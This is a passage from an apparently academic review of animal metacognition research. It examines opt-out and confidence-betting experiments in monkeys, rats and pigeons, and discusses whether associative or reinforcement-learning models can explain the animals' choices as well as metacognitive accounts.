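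Training the simulated animal on all the delays did not solve the problem, and in some cases made it worse. Adding the elapsed delay as a second cue let the animal learn a separate set of payoffs for each delay. This matters because an extreme remembered value is good evidence after a short delay but weak evidence after a long one. With the second cue, the animal opted out more as the delay grew, and it was more accurate on chosen trials than on forced ones (about 82% versus 69% in the example, with noise of 2).

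For simplicity, the model assumes that the animal measures the delay perfectly, although real animals probably judge it with some noise. The paper also addresses the objection that Hampton's monkeys had only 100 trials with the varied delays, which may be too few to learn a new cutoff for each one. Its reply is that both monkeys already had extensive training with two delays and could have generalized from those.

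They add that one of the two monkeys was no more accurate on chosen trials in this test, and they take this as proof that it had quickly learned to base its choices on the delay alone. This is reasonable evidence about that monkey, but it does not show that the other one learned cutoffs for a combination of memory and delay.

Jozefowiez and colleagues also suggest a simpler explanation. A memory might be present or absent at the test, and is more likely to be absent after a longer delay. An animal could learn from reward to take the test when the memory is present and decline when it is absent. Its choice would depend on whether it remembered the picture, but it would not need to know whether it did. This explanation also accounts for why Hampton's monkeys declined so often when there had been no sample to remember.

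### Why pigeons often fail the accuracy test

Pigeons often meet the first criterion for metacognition but not the second. In the memory experiments by Inman and Shettleworth (1999) and Sutton and Shettleworth (2008), pigeons opted out more after longer delays, but were no more accurate on trials they chose to take than on forced ones. Sole, Shettleworth and Bennett (2003) found a similar pattern when pigeons judged the density of pixels.

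Jozefowiez and colleagues suggest that the pigeons in the memory tasks relied on the length of the delay. A long delay usually means a low chance of reward, so a pigeon can learn to opt out after one without consulting its memory. They say the delay overshadows the memory, meaning that the more noticeable cue controls the pigeon's choice. But a pigeon may remember the sample well on one trial and poorly on another with the same delay, so opting out based on delay alone doesn't change its accuracy at that delay.

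They prefer this explanation to the claim that pigeons lack metacognition. They argue that an animal without metacognition should opt out rarely or at the same rate on every trial. That doesn't follow, because such an animal could use the delay as they describe. Their explanation is still better, because it identifies the cue the pigeon uses, which an experimenter can then vary.

The density results are harder to explain this way, because there was no memory delay for the pigeons to attend to. A pigeon that opts out near the boundary must be using density in some form, and the model then predicts a chosen-forced advantage. Perhaps the pigeon forms a new percept for each decision. It would still opt out most often near the boundary, but the noise that led it to take the test would be unrelated to the noise in its later answer. In their reply to Smith's team, Jozefowiez and colleagues acknowledge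 that it is not yet clear what information pigeons use.

### Transfer and the response from Crystal and Foote

The model stores payoffs for particular percepts, so it has trouble explaining how an animal applies an opt-out response or a confidence judgment to a very different task. Jozefowiez and colleagues think it can explain transfer to a new task that uses the same kind of stimulus, such as another density judgment. It can also explain transfer to a different kind of stimulus if the animal generalizes from the old one. But they admit that it may not explain how monkeys that learned to judge their confidence in a perceptual task then did so in a memory task, where such generalization is implausible.

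Crystal and Foote treat the expected-payoff model as another version of the explanation from Smith's team, because responses compete in both, and they examine only the Smith version in detail. They explain transfer by a flat opt-out strength, which the animal could carry into a new task as a general habit. The expected-payoff model has no such habit unless it also assumes that the payoff for opting out carries over.

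The two teams also want different things from future research. Crystal and Foote call for new methods and an agreed standard for showing metacognition. If an experiment produced results that only metacognition could explain, they would be willing to reinterpret the older results as metacognition too. Jozefowiez and colleagues ask for a formal model of metacognition that fits the data better than its rivals, and in 2009 they knew of none. They would not accept the failure of existing models as proof of metacognition, because someone might later find a better model without it.

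### Probability and confidence

The model calculates something that looks a lot like confidence. Given the percept x, the larger of P(S1 | x) and P(S2 | x) is the probability that the better answer is correct, and the expected payoffs vary smoothly with these probabilities. Jozefowiez and colleagues say their model has no room for uncertainty because it always assigns a given percept to one response, but that describes only the final choice.

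The animal need not calculate those probabilities, however. In the full account of the model, the animal links each percept to the payoffs it has received for each response. An animal that had earned an average of 3.9 pellets for answering after a certain percept could store that average without knowing that it reflects a 65% chance of six pellets. The modeler would then use Bayes' theorem to work out what the animal should have learned from long experience.

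A stored payoff also differs from a measure of confidence. If the reward for a correct answer doubled, the payoff for answering would rise, but the chance of being correct would stay the same. An animal that stored that chance separately from the reward could adjust to the new amount at once, while one that stored only average payoffs would have to relearn them.

Even if an animal did calculate P(S1 | x), it might only be representing the world, since this is the probability that stimulus S1 occurred. That probability equals the probability that response R1 would be correct. Whether it therefore represents the animal's own chance of success depends on what makes a representation about one thing rather than another, which the model's equations do not specify.

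## Learning from reward trial by trial, and the problem of delayed feedback

The fixed-strength and expected-payoff models start with their values already set. An animal has to learn those values from the outcomes of its choices, and reinforcement learning provides a simple rule for how it might do so. The rule works best when food or a time-out follows each answer. To test whether monkeys depend on such a rule, experimenters have withheld all feedback until the end of a block of trials.

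### Updating a value

Suppose that an animal keeps a value V for giving its better answer to a particular percept. After each answer, it corrects that value:

V ← V + α × (reward − V)

The arrow means the result on the right replaces the old V. The part in brackets is the prediction error. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets what fraction of that error the animal corrects on each trial.

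Suppose α is 0.1, a correct answer gives a reward of 1, a wrong answer gives −3, and V starts at 0. A correct answer raises V to 0.1. If a wrong answer follows, the prediction error is −3.1, so V falls by 0.31 to −0.21. When V is near zero, one wrong answer lowers it by about as much as three correct answers raise it.

As long as the animal keeps answering, V drifts toward the average payoff and then fluctuates around it. For a percept the animal gets right 95% of the time, the average payoff is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.8. For one it gets right 60% of the time, it is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. On average, each answer closes a tenth of the remaining gap between V and the average payoff, so 22 answers close about 90% of the initial gap.

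Opting out earns nothing in this example, so its value stays at 0. An animal that chooses the higher-valued response will therefore learn to answer the 95% percept and decline the 60% one. The value of answering crosses zero at 75% accuracy, the threshold the earlier formula gave for these payoffs.

### Similar percepts and variable choices

An animal that learned about each percept separately would learn slowly, because it would seldom have exactly the same percept twice. Most models therefore include generalization, which means that an outcome also changes the values of similar percepts. One way to write this is

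V(y) ← V(y) + α × g × (reward − V(y))

where y is any percept and g is its similarity to the one the animal has just had. The similarity is 1 for that same percept and shrinks toward 0 with distance, perhaps along the exponential curve that Shepard found. If g is 0.5, an error that lowers one value from 0 to −0.3 lowers the other from 0 to −0.15.

Generalization lets the animal make a reasonable choice about a new percept. It also blurs the boundary between percepts worth answering and those worth declining, because errors on hard trials lower the value of answering slightly easier ones.

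The animal also needs a rule for turning values into choices. The static models always make the strongest response, but many learning models choose with some randomness:

P(answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (V − U)))

Here U is the value of opting out, and β controls how closely choices follow the values. With β = 5 and U = 0, the animal answers 98% of the time when V is 0.8 and 5% of the time when V is −0.6. When V equals U, it answers half the time. The same percept can therefore lead to different choices on different trials.

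### What opting out prevents an animal from learning

When an animal opts out, its estimate of the value of answering doesn't change, because it gets no outcome to learn from. If a run of bad luck has made that estimate too low, the animal can keep opting out and never correct it.

Suppose an animal always makes the response with the higher value and answers when the two are equal. For the percept it would get right 95% of the time, if V starts at 0, an error on any of the first four answers pushes V below zero. The animal then opts out every time, so it never gets the outcomes that would correct V. This would happen to about 19% of such animals, even though answering is worth 0.8 on average.

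Because its choices are partly random, an animal whose V is too low still answers now and then and can correct it, but this can take many trials. When V is too high, the animal answers often and soon corrects it. Over time, the animal therefore opts out more than the true payoffs justify. The table shows how often it would opt out in the long run with β = 5, no generalization and an opt-out value fixed at 0.

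| Accuracy when it answers | Average payoff | Opts out if it knows that payoff | Opts out if it learns with α = 0.01 | Opts out if it learns with α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.8 | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| 80% | 0.2 | 27% | 30% | 75% |
| 60% | −0.6 | 95% | 96% | over 99% |

The effect is largest at 80% accuracy, where the fast learner opts out on three trials out of four even though answering is the better choice. The slow learner almost avoids the problem, but it needs about 230 answers to close 90% of the gap.

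A constant α is a simplification. Psychologists call the constant version the Rescorla-Wagner model, and *Complementary contributions of basolateral amygdala and orbitofrontal cortex to value learning* compares how well it and more flexible versions fit individual rats' choices. The version that best matched the control rats learned faster after surprising outcomes, but this effect was weaker when the rats could expect outcomes to vary. Outcomes vary a lot for hard percepts, so a rat that learns this way might be less discouraged by a few errors.

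Forced trials should also reduce the bias, because the animal gets an outcome even when it would have opted out. Foote and Crystal's rats had forced trials, but the monkeys in the original sparse-dense task did not, so this kind of learning could have made the monkeys opt out more than they should.

The bias looks much like risk aversion, so some of what Jozefowiez and colleagues attribute to the rats' dislike of risk could come from how the rats learned. Their model can't separate the two explanations because it describes an animal that has finished learning.

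### Feedback after the block

To use the update rule, an animal has to connect each outcome with the percept and response that led to it. Computer scientists call this the credit assignment problem. In *Dissociating uncertainty responses and reinforcement signals in the comparative study of uncertainty*, Smith, Redford and colleagues (2006) tried to make this problem as hard as possible.

Two monkeys completed blocks of sparse-dense trials with no feedback until the end of each block. Smith and colleagues explain in their 2009 review that a monkey then received all the food for its correct answers, followed by all the time-outs for its errors. It could tell how well it had done overall but not which answers had been wrong.

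A simple learner might respond by moving every value it used in the block toward the block's average payoff. Suppose a block has 20 trials, with a random mix of the 95% and 60% percepts. Each answer contributes only a twentieth of the average, so the learned value of answering an easy percept ends up 0.04 above the value of opting out, instead of 0.8. For a hard percept, it ends up 0.03 below, instead of 0.6. With β = 5, the learner would answer about 55% of the easy trials and 46% of the hard ones.

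That ranking is correct, so delayed feedback leaves some information. But the differences are tiny compared with chance variation, which typically moves a block's average payoff by about 0.37. A monkey that learned this way would need a very large number of blocks to learn it, and even then it would not prefer declining hard trials as strongly as real monkeys do.

Temporal-difference learning, the best-known reinforcement learning method for delayed reward, passes value back from a reward to the events that reliably come before it. It would help little here, because another random trial follows each answer, right or wrong, and the outcomes at the end come in a different order from the answers.

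In *Formal models in animal-metacognition research*, Smith, Zakrzewski and Church (2015) suggest that immediate feedback could strengthen connections from visual cortex to motor cortex, perhaps with the help of cells in the caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the brain. They argue that when feedback comes only after a block of trials, credit is difficult to assign and this kind of learning can't use its normal pathways.

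Daw, Niv and Dayan, in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, describe a trade-off between methods that are simple to compute, such as storing values, and methods that use experience more flexibly and efficiently. Instead of relying on stored values, an animal could keep a model of the task, such as where the boundary lies and what happens after an error, and use it to work out which boxes are risky. It would then need much less feedback about particular trials. This would be more than associative learning, but the model could still be entirely about boxes, food and time-outs.

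### One monkey's misplaced boundary

One of the two monkeys still declined hard trials under delayed feedback, and he kept doing so when the researchers moved him to new sparse-dense tasks with different pixel densities. When Smith's team modeled the associative explanations in 2008, they used his choices to test the error-based model, in which answering a percept becomes less attractive the more errors the animal has made by answering it.

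The monkey treated level 16 as the boundary between sparse and dense, although the true boundary was level 21, so he usually misclassified boxes just below the true boundary as dense. He opted out equally often at levels 12 and 20, even though his answers were 92% correct at level 12 and 22% correct at level 20. With the payoffs used above, answering would be worth 0.68 at level 12 and −2.12 at level 20. An animal that had tracked the outcomes would have opted out far more often at level 20.

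Smith's team gave the model the monkey's perceptual noise, his misplaced boundary and the errors these would produce. They then looked for the sensitivity to errors and opt-out strength that best fit his responses. The model's predictions were off by about 5% on average across the monkey's 120 response rates, and by 7% for opt-outs between levels 1 and 31.

Some of that misfit comes from the ordinary variability of a real animal. A 2013 experiment gives an idea of how much. A macaque named Murph did about 3,000 sparse-dense trials with feedback after every answer. Smith and colleagues fitted the same kind of model to Murph's choices, and its predictions were off by less than 2% on average.

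The fitted numbers show what went wrong for the monkey with delayed feedback. If the error rates are percentages, Murph opts out in the model when a percept leads to errors more than about 22% of the time. The other monkey's threshold is about 50%, so in the model he opts out only when he would do worse than guessing.

Those percepts lie between his own boundary at 16 and the true one at 21. If all densities are equally common, a box that looks like level 18 is sparse about two times in three, but he would call it dense. A box that looks like level 14 is also usually sparse, and he would call it sparse. An accurate record of his errors would therefore give him reason to opt out just above level 16 but not just below it. He opted out on both sides, mostly when a box looked to be between levels 13 and 19.

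This is good evidence that he was not using an accurate record of his errors, but it comes from only one monkey, since the other did not show the pattern. It also leaves open a different associative explanation. If the strengths of the "sparse" and "dense" responses happened to cross at level 16, and the opt-out response was stronger than both there, he would opt out on both sides of his own boundary.

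Smith's team considered a similar explanation, in which the monkey remembers rewards for dense boxes better than rewards for sparse ones. They objected that a modeler would have to explain why the monkey developed this bias when he showed no sign of tracking the feedback and his misplaced boundary was losing him food. The objection is reasonable, but it assumes that his learned strengths came only from delayed feedback.

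### Le Pelley's associative model

In *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals* (2010), Couchman and colleagues also tested people and monkeys on new tasks, giving them summary feedback only after they had completed a block of trials. Both species still declined the hardest trials. The researchers suggested that the monkeys were monitoring their own decisions, though not necessarily with full self-awareness or consciousness.

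Le Pelley (2012), in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?*, rejects the claim that this result rules out associative learning. He reports that a simple associative model of reinforcement learning accounts for the study's key findings and for several others that researchers had used to challenge associative models.

According to Smith and colleagues, Le Pelley assumes that an animal has a register for each pairing of stimulus and response. The animal updates these registers over trials, so the registers and its choices come to reflect its history of reward. The 2008 error-based model does not include this kind of learning.

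A reward-driven model could explain opting out even when some rewards come too late to be of use. As Le Pelley describes the 2010 study, the most difficult trials were the only ones on which the monkeys' feedback was always delayed. The animals could still learn from feedback on easier trials and generalize to the harder ones.

The 2006 experiment left the same possibility open. Smith's team wrote in 2008 that the monkey had never received trial-by-trial feedback in the new tasks. But in the 2009 review, Smith and colleagues wrote that he did receive it for brief periods at the start of each task, on the sparsest and densest boxes.

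A small example, separate from Le Pelley's simulations, shows how this could be enough. Suppose an animal has learned the values of the responses "sparse" and "dense" only at the two ends of a 41-level density scale. "Sparse" has a value of 1 at level 1 and −3 at level 41, and "dense" has the reverse. Each value spreads to the other levels, multiplied by e^(−0.1 × distance), and the animal values each response by adding the contributions from both ends at the level it perceives.

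At level 10, "sparse" gets a value of about 0.41 from the near end and −0.14 from the far end, or 0.27 in total, so the animal answers. At level 21, both answers are worth about −0.27, so opting out is better because it is worth 0. The animal opts out for every percept from level 16 to 26, even though it has never had feedback on a hard trial.

The result depends on the penalty being larger than the reward. If an error counted as −1, one answer would have a positive value everywhere except at the exact midpoint, and the animal would almost never opt out. The animal would also have to make many errors on the easiest boxes to learn a value near −3, and it might stop making them long before then. A small positive value for opting out, carried over from earlier tasks, could make up for a weaker penalty.

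Feedback at the end of a block could help set that value. An animal can learn from a block's total food and time-outs whether it did better when it opted out more, even though the totals don't show which answers were wrong. Adjusting its general willingness to opt out is much easier than learning a separate value for every percept.

This kind of explanation fits the monkey whose boundary was at level 16 less well. In the example, the opt-out range is centered on the true boundary because both ends of the scale have equal influence. The dense end would need about 2.7 times the influence of the sparse end to move the center down to level 16. Uneven early training might produce such an imbalance, but a modeler should have separate evidence for it before using it to explain the monkey's choices. His opt-out range was also only about half as wide as the one in the example.

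The experiments are therefore strong evidence against the explanation that the monkeys learn only from immediate feedback on the same hard percepts, but weaker evidence against the explanation that they generalize from easy percepts. An experimenter could test for generalization by varying which easy boxes come with immediate feedback and seeing whether the monkeys' opt-outs change.

### The monkey researchers' reply

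In a 2014 article, Smith and colleagues, who ran the monkey experiments, call the associative descriptions "failed" and recommend a different approach that would bring comparative psychology closer to cognitive science. Their exchange with Le Pelley that year was largely about how he defined associative learning. The definition matters because a broad enough one could cover almost any behavior an animal learns through reward, including behavior that depends on its memories or on the state of its own decisions.

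In their 2015 paper, Smith and colleagues criticize how people use models like his. They report that editors and reviewers have recommended rejecting articles because an associative model fit the data. A distinguished colleague told them of turning against the idea of animal metacognition because of such fits. They argue that a mathematical fit can't establish which psychological process produced the behavior, and say they don't want to prejudge the right interpretation either.

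That objection is to what people infer from Le Pelley's model, and it would apply even if the model matched every choice the monkeys made. It doesn't restore the original claim that delayed feedback rules out associative learning. One workable associative model is enough to undermine that claim, whether or not monkeys use it.

Evans, Smith and colleagues also object, in *The misbehaviour of a metacognitive monkey*, that the critics always treat reinforcement as the delivery and eating of earned food. Reward in a learning model is just a number, so a modeler could also include relief at avoiding a time-out or satisfaction at getting an answer right. But each addition gives the model more freedom to fit the data, so the modeler would need to measure those rewards independently.

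Robert Hampton, who ran the monkey memory experiment described earlier, took a position between the two sides. In *Metacognition as discrimination*, Basile and Hampton (2014) agree with much of the criticism of associative models but doubt that the alternative from Smith's team does much to specify how metacognition works. They propose treating metacognition as a discrimination problem and studying it with psychophysics, which measures how responses change with a stimulus. Researchers would then ask which signals an animal can tell apart when it decides whether to opt out.

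These papers did not settle the disagreement. The 2024 review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* describes a consensus that low-level associative learning cannot fully explain the animals' behavior, and it lists delayed feedback among the controls researchers have tried. It also concedes that none of the experimental designs it compares entirely rules out explanations without metacognition.

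## What a good fit does and does not show

Smith and colleagues based their 2015 objection on the choices of Murph, the macaque whose sparse-dense judgments an associative model fit closely. They also fit a second model, which they call metacognitive, to the same choices, and it fit slightly better. The two models describe almost the same behavior, so a good fit by either is limited evidence about Murph's mind.

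### Two models of one monkey

Murph judged boxes at 60 density levels. The correct response was "sparse" for levels 1 to 30 and "dense" for levels 31 to 60. Opting out led straight to the next trial, with no food, time-out or feedback. With three possible responses at each level, a model has 180 response proportions to fit.

The associative model is the error-based one from 2008, in which the strength of answering falls as errors become more common and the strength of opting out stays constant. The metacognitive model sorts the same noisy percepts with two cutoffs, like the target observers from 2008. Smith's team calls the cutoffs confidence criteria because it assumes that percepts between them leave the monkey with low confidence.

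| | Associative model | Metacognitive model |
|---|---|---|
| Best-fitting values | sensitivity 0.101, opt-out strength 0.108 | criteria at 27.1 and 34.2 |
| Average error per proportion | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| Sum of squared errors | 0.202 | 0.126 |

The team then tested whether the models could be told apart. They treated the associative model's predictions for Murph as an animal's choices and fit the metacognitive model to them. The average difference was 0.0013, less than a tenth of either model's error on Murph's actual choices.

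To test the other direction, they used the metacognitive model to simulate 17 performers. The first had both criteria at level 30 and never opted out. For each subsequent performer, they moved both criteria one level farther from 30, ending at 14 and 46. They then fitted the associative model to each performer. Wider opt-out ranges required higher opt-out strengths, and an S-shaped logistic curve explained 99.93% of the variance in that strength. This percentage measures how regularly one model's parameter translates into the other's, not how closely the associative model matched the 17 performers.

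Smith and colleagues conclude that the models are "exactly the same mathematical thing" and that researchers should drop them from the debate about metacognition.

### Why the models agree

The agreement follows from the shape of the curves. The animal opts out when f(x), the strength of the better answer for a percept x, is less than t, the flat opt-out strength. If f falls steadily toward the boundary from both sides, it crosses t once on each side, at points a and b. The animal then opts out exactly when x lies between a and b, which is the rule in the metacognitive model.

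With the same perceptual noise σ, both models opt out of a stimulus at level s with probability

P(opt out | s) = Φ((b − s) / σ) − Φ((a − s) / σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its center. The strengths f and t affect this probability only by fixing a and b.

We can check this against the 2008 simulation of the rats' task. Solving e^(−0.098 × d) = 0.110 for the distance d from either end of the scale gives the crossing points mentioned earlier, about 23.5 and 48.5. The target observer answered "short" up to level 23 and "long" from level 49. If percepts come in whole levels, the two rules make the same choice for every percept, and the 0.4% difference between the simulations is due to chance.

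For Murph, the curves cross at the 22% error rate given earlier. The density at which he reaches that error rate depends on his perceptual noise. With noise of about 4.6 levels, he reaches it 3.55 levels from the boundary, which is half the distance between his two fitted criteria.

This calculation also produces the S-shaped curve. If the noise is 4.6 levels and the sensitivity stays at 0.101, an opt-out range 8 levels wide requires an opt-out strength of 0.14, a range of 16 levels requires 0.66, and a range of 24 requires 0.96.

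The models don't quite correspond, because the associative model is less flexible. Smith's team counts two free parameters in each model, but the associative model's two act as a single number, because it opts out when the error rate exceeds ln(1/t) divided by the sensitivity. Changing that number widens or narrows the opt-out range but can't shift it to one side, whereas two separate criteria can do both.

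The metacognitive model probably fit Murph better only because his opt-out range was slightly off-center. His fitted criteria are centered on level 30.65, whereas the 17 simulated performers are centered on level 30. If the associative model was also centered on 30, the mismatch would add roughly 0.075 to its sum of squared errors, which is nearly all of the 0.076 difference between the models.

### What a working model can rule out

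Murph's data give almost no reason to prefer either the associative explanation or its rival, because both predicted the same curves. A good fit can be evidence for a model if its rivals predicted something different. Concluding that Murph is an associative learner because an associative learner would produce his curves is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Smith and colleagues compare it to concluding that it is raining because someone is carrying an umbrella, when that person may want to keep off the sun.

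Critics of the animal experiments can also use the fit to support the more modest conclusion that selective opting out does not require metarepresentation. One working system that opts out of hard trials without representing its own states is enough to show this. Researchers who treat selective opting out as a sign of metacognition assume that an animal without metacognition would not do it, and *When does metacognition evolve in the opt-out paradigm?* describes this inference as still common.

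The 2015 paper does not refute this conclusion and comes close to stating it in one passage. Smith's team writes that fully conscious metacognition and purely associative responding would produce the same data pattern. If so, the pattern can occur without conscious metacognition.

Their best reply is that the models are only mathematics and contain no psychological processes. If so, an equation that reproduces Murph's curve is not an example of an animal without metarepresentation. This reply has some force against the model they fitted, because they chose its opt-out strength by searching for the best match to his choices. It has much less force against a model such as Le Pelley's, which learns its response strengths from rewards, because a programmer could run such a model in a robot and list everything the robot stores.

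Smith's team also argues that if the fit of a metacognitive model doesn't confirm metacognition, the fit of an associative model shouldn't confirm associative learning, and they admit that their own 2008 paper treated the two unequally. They are right when the question is which process Murph used. But the two kinds of model aren't equivalent when the question is whether opting out requires metarepresentation. One example of opting out without metarepresentation shows that it isn't required, while an example with it would leave the question open.

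The metacognitive model also has no metarepresentation. It compares a percept of density with two cutoffs, and calling those cutoffs confidence criteria does not change the computation.

Some researchers have acted on the modest conclusion. Crystal recalls that he and Foote had planned to test whether their rats would immediately decline hard trials in a new task. He writes that models without metacognition then undermined the prospects for demonstrating it. Jozefowiez and colleagues go further and suggest that animals may lack metacognition altogether. They say that Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, almost compels that conclusion. A good fit supports it only in combination with Occam's razor, so it matters whether the associative explanation is simpler.

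### Which explanation is simpler?

Comparative psychologists have their own version of the razor, Conwy Lloyd Morgan's canon, which is not to explain an animal's behavior by a higher psychological process if a lower one would explain it. *Why the study of comparative psychology is important to neuroscientists* points out that Morgan added a qualification in 1903, that the canon does not exclude a higher process if independent evidence already shows that the animal has it. Whether the canon rules out a higher process in monkeys therefore depends a good deal on other experiments.

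In a survey of animal-cognition researchers, *The hidden side of animal cognition research*, more than 70% agreed that the canon is important for interpreting experiments. Many who added comments called it ambiguous or warned against applying it blindly. Mercado (2016), in *Interpretations without justification*, notes that several philosophers reject it as a way to choose between explanations. One of them, Starzak, would replace it with principles that all sciences share.

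Smith and colleagues deny that associative explanations are simpler in this case. They complain that critics switch to a new explanation whenever an experiment counts against the last, moving from aversion to particular stimuli to reward history, then to reward maximization, and so on. They argue that one general ability to monitor uncertainty would explain the behavior across perception, memory, timing and foraging.

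The complaint is fair when the explanation changes from task to task. But the general ability looks simple partly because no one has spelled out how it works. It would have to draw on perceived density in one task and memory traces in another, and compare each with the value of opting out. A model that specified all this might be no simpler than a reward learner.

Smith's team also argues from shared ancestry. People and monkeys produce nearly identical graphs in some of these tasks, and they have brain structures inherited from a common ancestor. Explaining the human graph by metacognition and the monkey graph by association would require two mechanisms where one might be enough. The team points out that no one would explain the same data from younger and older adults in such different ways.

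The similarity between people's choices and animals' choices is a good reason to look for similar explanations, especially for monkeys, though it is a weaker reason for rats and dolphins. But it doesn't show what the shared explanation is. Jozefowiez and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from it, arguing that if a model without metacognition accounts for the animals' choices, it may account for people's too. People do report feeling uncertain in these tasks, but the report could accompany the choice without causing it.

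More fundamentally, Jozefowiez's team argues that metacognition is not yet an explanation, because researchers define it by analogy with their own experience and by excluding associative learning, without proposing a process that anyone could compute. The team compares inferring metacognition from the failure of existing models to inferring intelligent design from a gap in evolutionary theory. They therefore demand a formal model of metacognition.

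The model with two criteria is computable and fit Murph slightly better, but it doesn't meet their demand, because nothing in it represents his own states. Opt-out curves may not be able to identify a model that does. Suppose a model calculates the animal's confidence, which falls steadily toward the boundary, and opts out when confidence drops below a fixed level. That rule also reduces to two criteria, so it can't fit the curves any better than a model that only compares densities. The lack of a metacognitive model that fits these curves better is therefore not evidence against metacognition.

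### The 2014 exchange

The *Journal of Comparative Psychology* published a debate on these questions in 2014. Smith, Couchman and Beran wrote the main article, and the commentators included Le Pelley, Basile and Hampton, and the philosopher Peter Carruthers. In their reply, *A Tale of Two Comparative Psychologies*, Smith, Couchman and Beran (2014) reported a strong consensus that understanding animal metacognition means looking beyond associationism.

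Any such consensus left a lot open. Le Pelley had defended associative learning only two years earlier, and Basile and Hampton's doubts about the alternative from Smith's team resembled the complaint from Jozefowiez's team. Carruthers, in *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, agreed with the criticism of associative explanations but saw little reason to think the animals were using metarepresentation.

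Carruthers argues that Smith's team uses "metacognition" for two different things. One is executive control, which includes directing attention and managing the contents of working memory (the information a mind keeps available for use). The other is metarepresentation. An animal could have executive control without metarepresentation, and he thinks the monkey experiments are strong evidence only for executive control.

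In a memory test, for example, a monkey could call up a mental image of the sample picture and follow the rule "take the test only if that picture was on the screen". The rule doesn't refer to the monkey's memory. A person using the same strategy might say that she took the test when she could remember the picture, but Carruthers sees little reason to think her choice depended on a thought about remembering.

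He gives a similar account of density judgments. The monkey imagines pressing the "dense" key, and its knowledge of the task makes that action seem likely to fail. The imagined action then feels bad, so the monkey opts out without needing to represent itself as uncertain.

If Carruthers is right, evidence against associative learning is not automatically evidence for metarepresentation. The debate between associative and metacognitive models can obscure this, because the word "metacognitive" covers both metarepresentation and non-associative processes that don't involve it. Beran (2019), who co-wrote the main 2014 article, still saw important empirical and theoretical challenges to accepting that some animals are metacognitive.

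### Models that could be told apart

Smith and colleagues accept some formal models, and their example of a good one comes from research on categories. Exemplar theory holds that an animal stores each example of a category separately and accepts a new item if it is similar enough to the stored ones. Even a perfectly typical item can't be close to all of them, so the theory predicts that the animal will sometimes reject it. But a macaque nearly always accepted the most typical items, and the model's predictions were off by about 10% for each type of item. The model failed because its assumption about how the animal stores categories led to this prediction whatever parameters were chosen.

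Smith's team goes too far in saying that the opt-out models lack this strength. Their own error-based model poorly fit the monkey who put his boundary at level 16, because an accurate record of his errors would have led him to opt out elsewhere. A model with two freely placed criteria could have fit his boundary wherever he put it. The models agree about Murph because he opted out where he made most of his errors. An associative model can therefore fail if the animal's history of errors and rewards determines where it should opt out. The expected-payoff model can also fail, because it predicts how choices will change with the amount of food.

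Learning models also predict how each choice depends on earlier trials, which a modeler can't test after adding up 3,000 trials. Suppose a box looks like level 32 to Murph, who wrongly calls it "dense." A reward learner should then become slightly more likely to opt out when another box looks like level 32 or 33, and its behavior should change less at level 28. An animal that simply became more cautious after an error would opt out more on both sides of the boundary.

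Carruthers proposes a test that would separate executive control from metarepresentation. He suggests studying people who have difficulty representing mental states, as he says people with autism or schizophrenia often do, but whose working memory and executive control are intact. He predicts that they will still opt out of hard trials but will judge their own uncertainty less accurately. If opting out depended on metarepresentation, they should do worse at both.

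A model of self-monitoring could also make distinctive predictions if it used information that is not in the percept, such as how attentive the animal is. Suppose an animal's perceptual noise is 4 levels when it is attentive and 10 when it is distracted, and the payoffs make answering worthwhile only above a 75% chance of being correct. If all densities are equally common and a box looks 5 levels from the boundary, an attentive animal has an 89% chance of being correct and a distracted one has a 69% chance. An animal that could detect its own distraction should therefore answer when attentive and opt out when distracted.

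If the two states were equally common, an animal that used only the apparent density would be right on 79% of such boxes, so it should always answer. No fixed curve of response strength over density could produce both choices for the same percept. An associative learner could still make both choices if it had a signal of its own distraction and learned separate values for each state, much as the expected-payoff model learned separate values for each delay.

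## Experiments designed to rule out reward history

A learner can attach a value only to something it can detect, such as the density of a box, the strength of a memory or the length of a delay. Researchers who doubt that reward history explains opting out have therefore tried to remove these cues. They have given monkeys problems with no reward history, separated the choice to opt out from the answer, and disrupted memory with magnetic pulses. In an early attempt, Smith and colleagues delayed all feedback to the end of a block, and one of their two monkeys coped with this.

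Defenders of reward learning have replied that animals may generalize from earlier tasks, opt out when their tendency to choose each of the other answers is weak, notice their own hesitation, or use the length of the delay as a cue. Some of these explanations have been developed into working models, while others are only suggestions.

### Problems with no history

An animal that opts out near a density boundary may have made many errors there before. Washburn, Smith and Shields (2006), in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) immediately generalize the uncertain response*, removed that history by giving monkeys new problems of a type made famous by the psychologist Harry Harlow. Each problem has two unfamiliar items, and the same one earns food every time. The first choice is a guess, but its outcome shows the monkey which item to choose from then on. The monkeys were significantly more likely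 to opt out when they had to guess than when they might know the answer.

This rules out a learned aversion to particular items, because the monkeys had never seen them before. But a reward learner could still bring a useful habit to each new problem. Suppose it keeps a value for each item and one for the opt-out symbol. New items start at 0, and the symbol has a value of 0.1 left over from earlier tasks. The symbol has the highest value on the first trial of every problem, so the learner tends to opt out. If it happens to answer correctly and that item's value rises to 0.5, it will answer on the next trial too.

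This learner behaves differently from a trained monkey after a first-trial error. The wrong item's value falls to −0.5, but the other item's value stays at 0, below 0.1, so the learner keeps opting out. A monkey that has mastered Harlow's problems knows the answer equally well after an error or a success. If such monkeys also answered equally readily in both cases, the learner would need a memory of the last trial and a rule for using it to match them.

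Smith's group mixed four tasks at random from one trial to the next, and four of five macaques still opted out adaptively. A learner could do this by storing separate values for each task, if it had enough practice with each. Transfer to a task the animal has not practiced is harder to explain this way.

### Bets on an answer already given

Kornell, Son and Terrace (2007) tested that kind of transfer by teaching rhesus monkeys to bet on their answers in perceptual tasks and then giving them a memory task. As *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* describes it, the monkey saw six pictures, picked the one that reappeared in a set of nine, and then chose a high- or low-confidence icon. The monkeys chose high confidence more often after correct answers than after errors.

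*A Similar Basis for Judging Confidence in Monkeys and Humans* (Ferrigno, Bueno and Cantlon, 2019) gives the usual payoffs in such tasks. A high bet wins three tokens if the answer was correct and loses three if it was wrong, while a low bet wins one token either way. Collecting enough tokens earns food. By the earlier formula, a high bet earns more tokens on average when the chance of being correct is above (1 + 3) / (3 + 3), or two-thirds.

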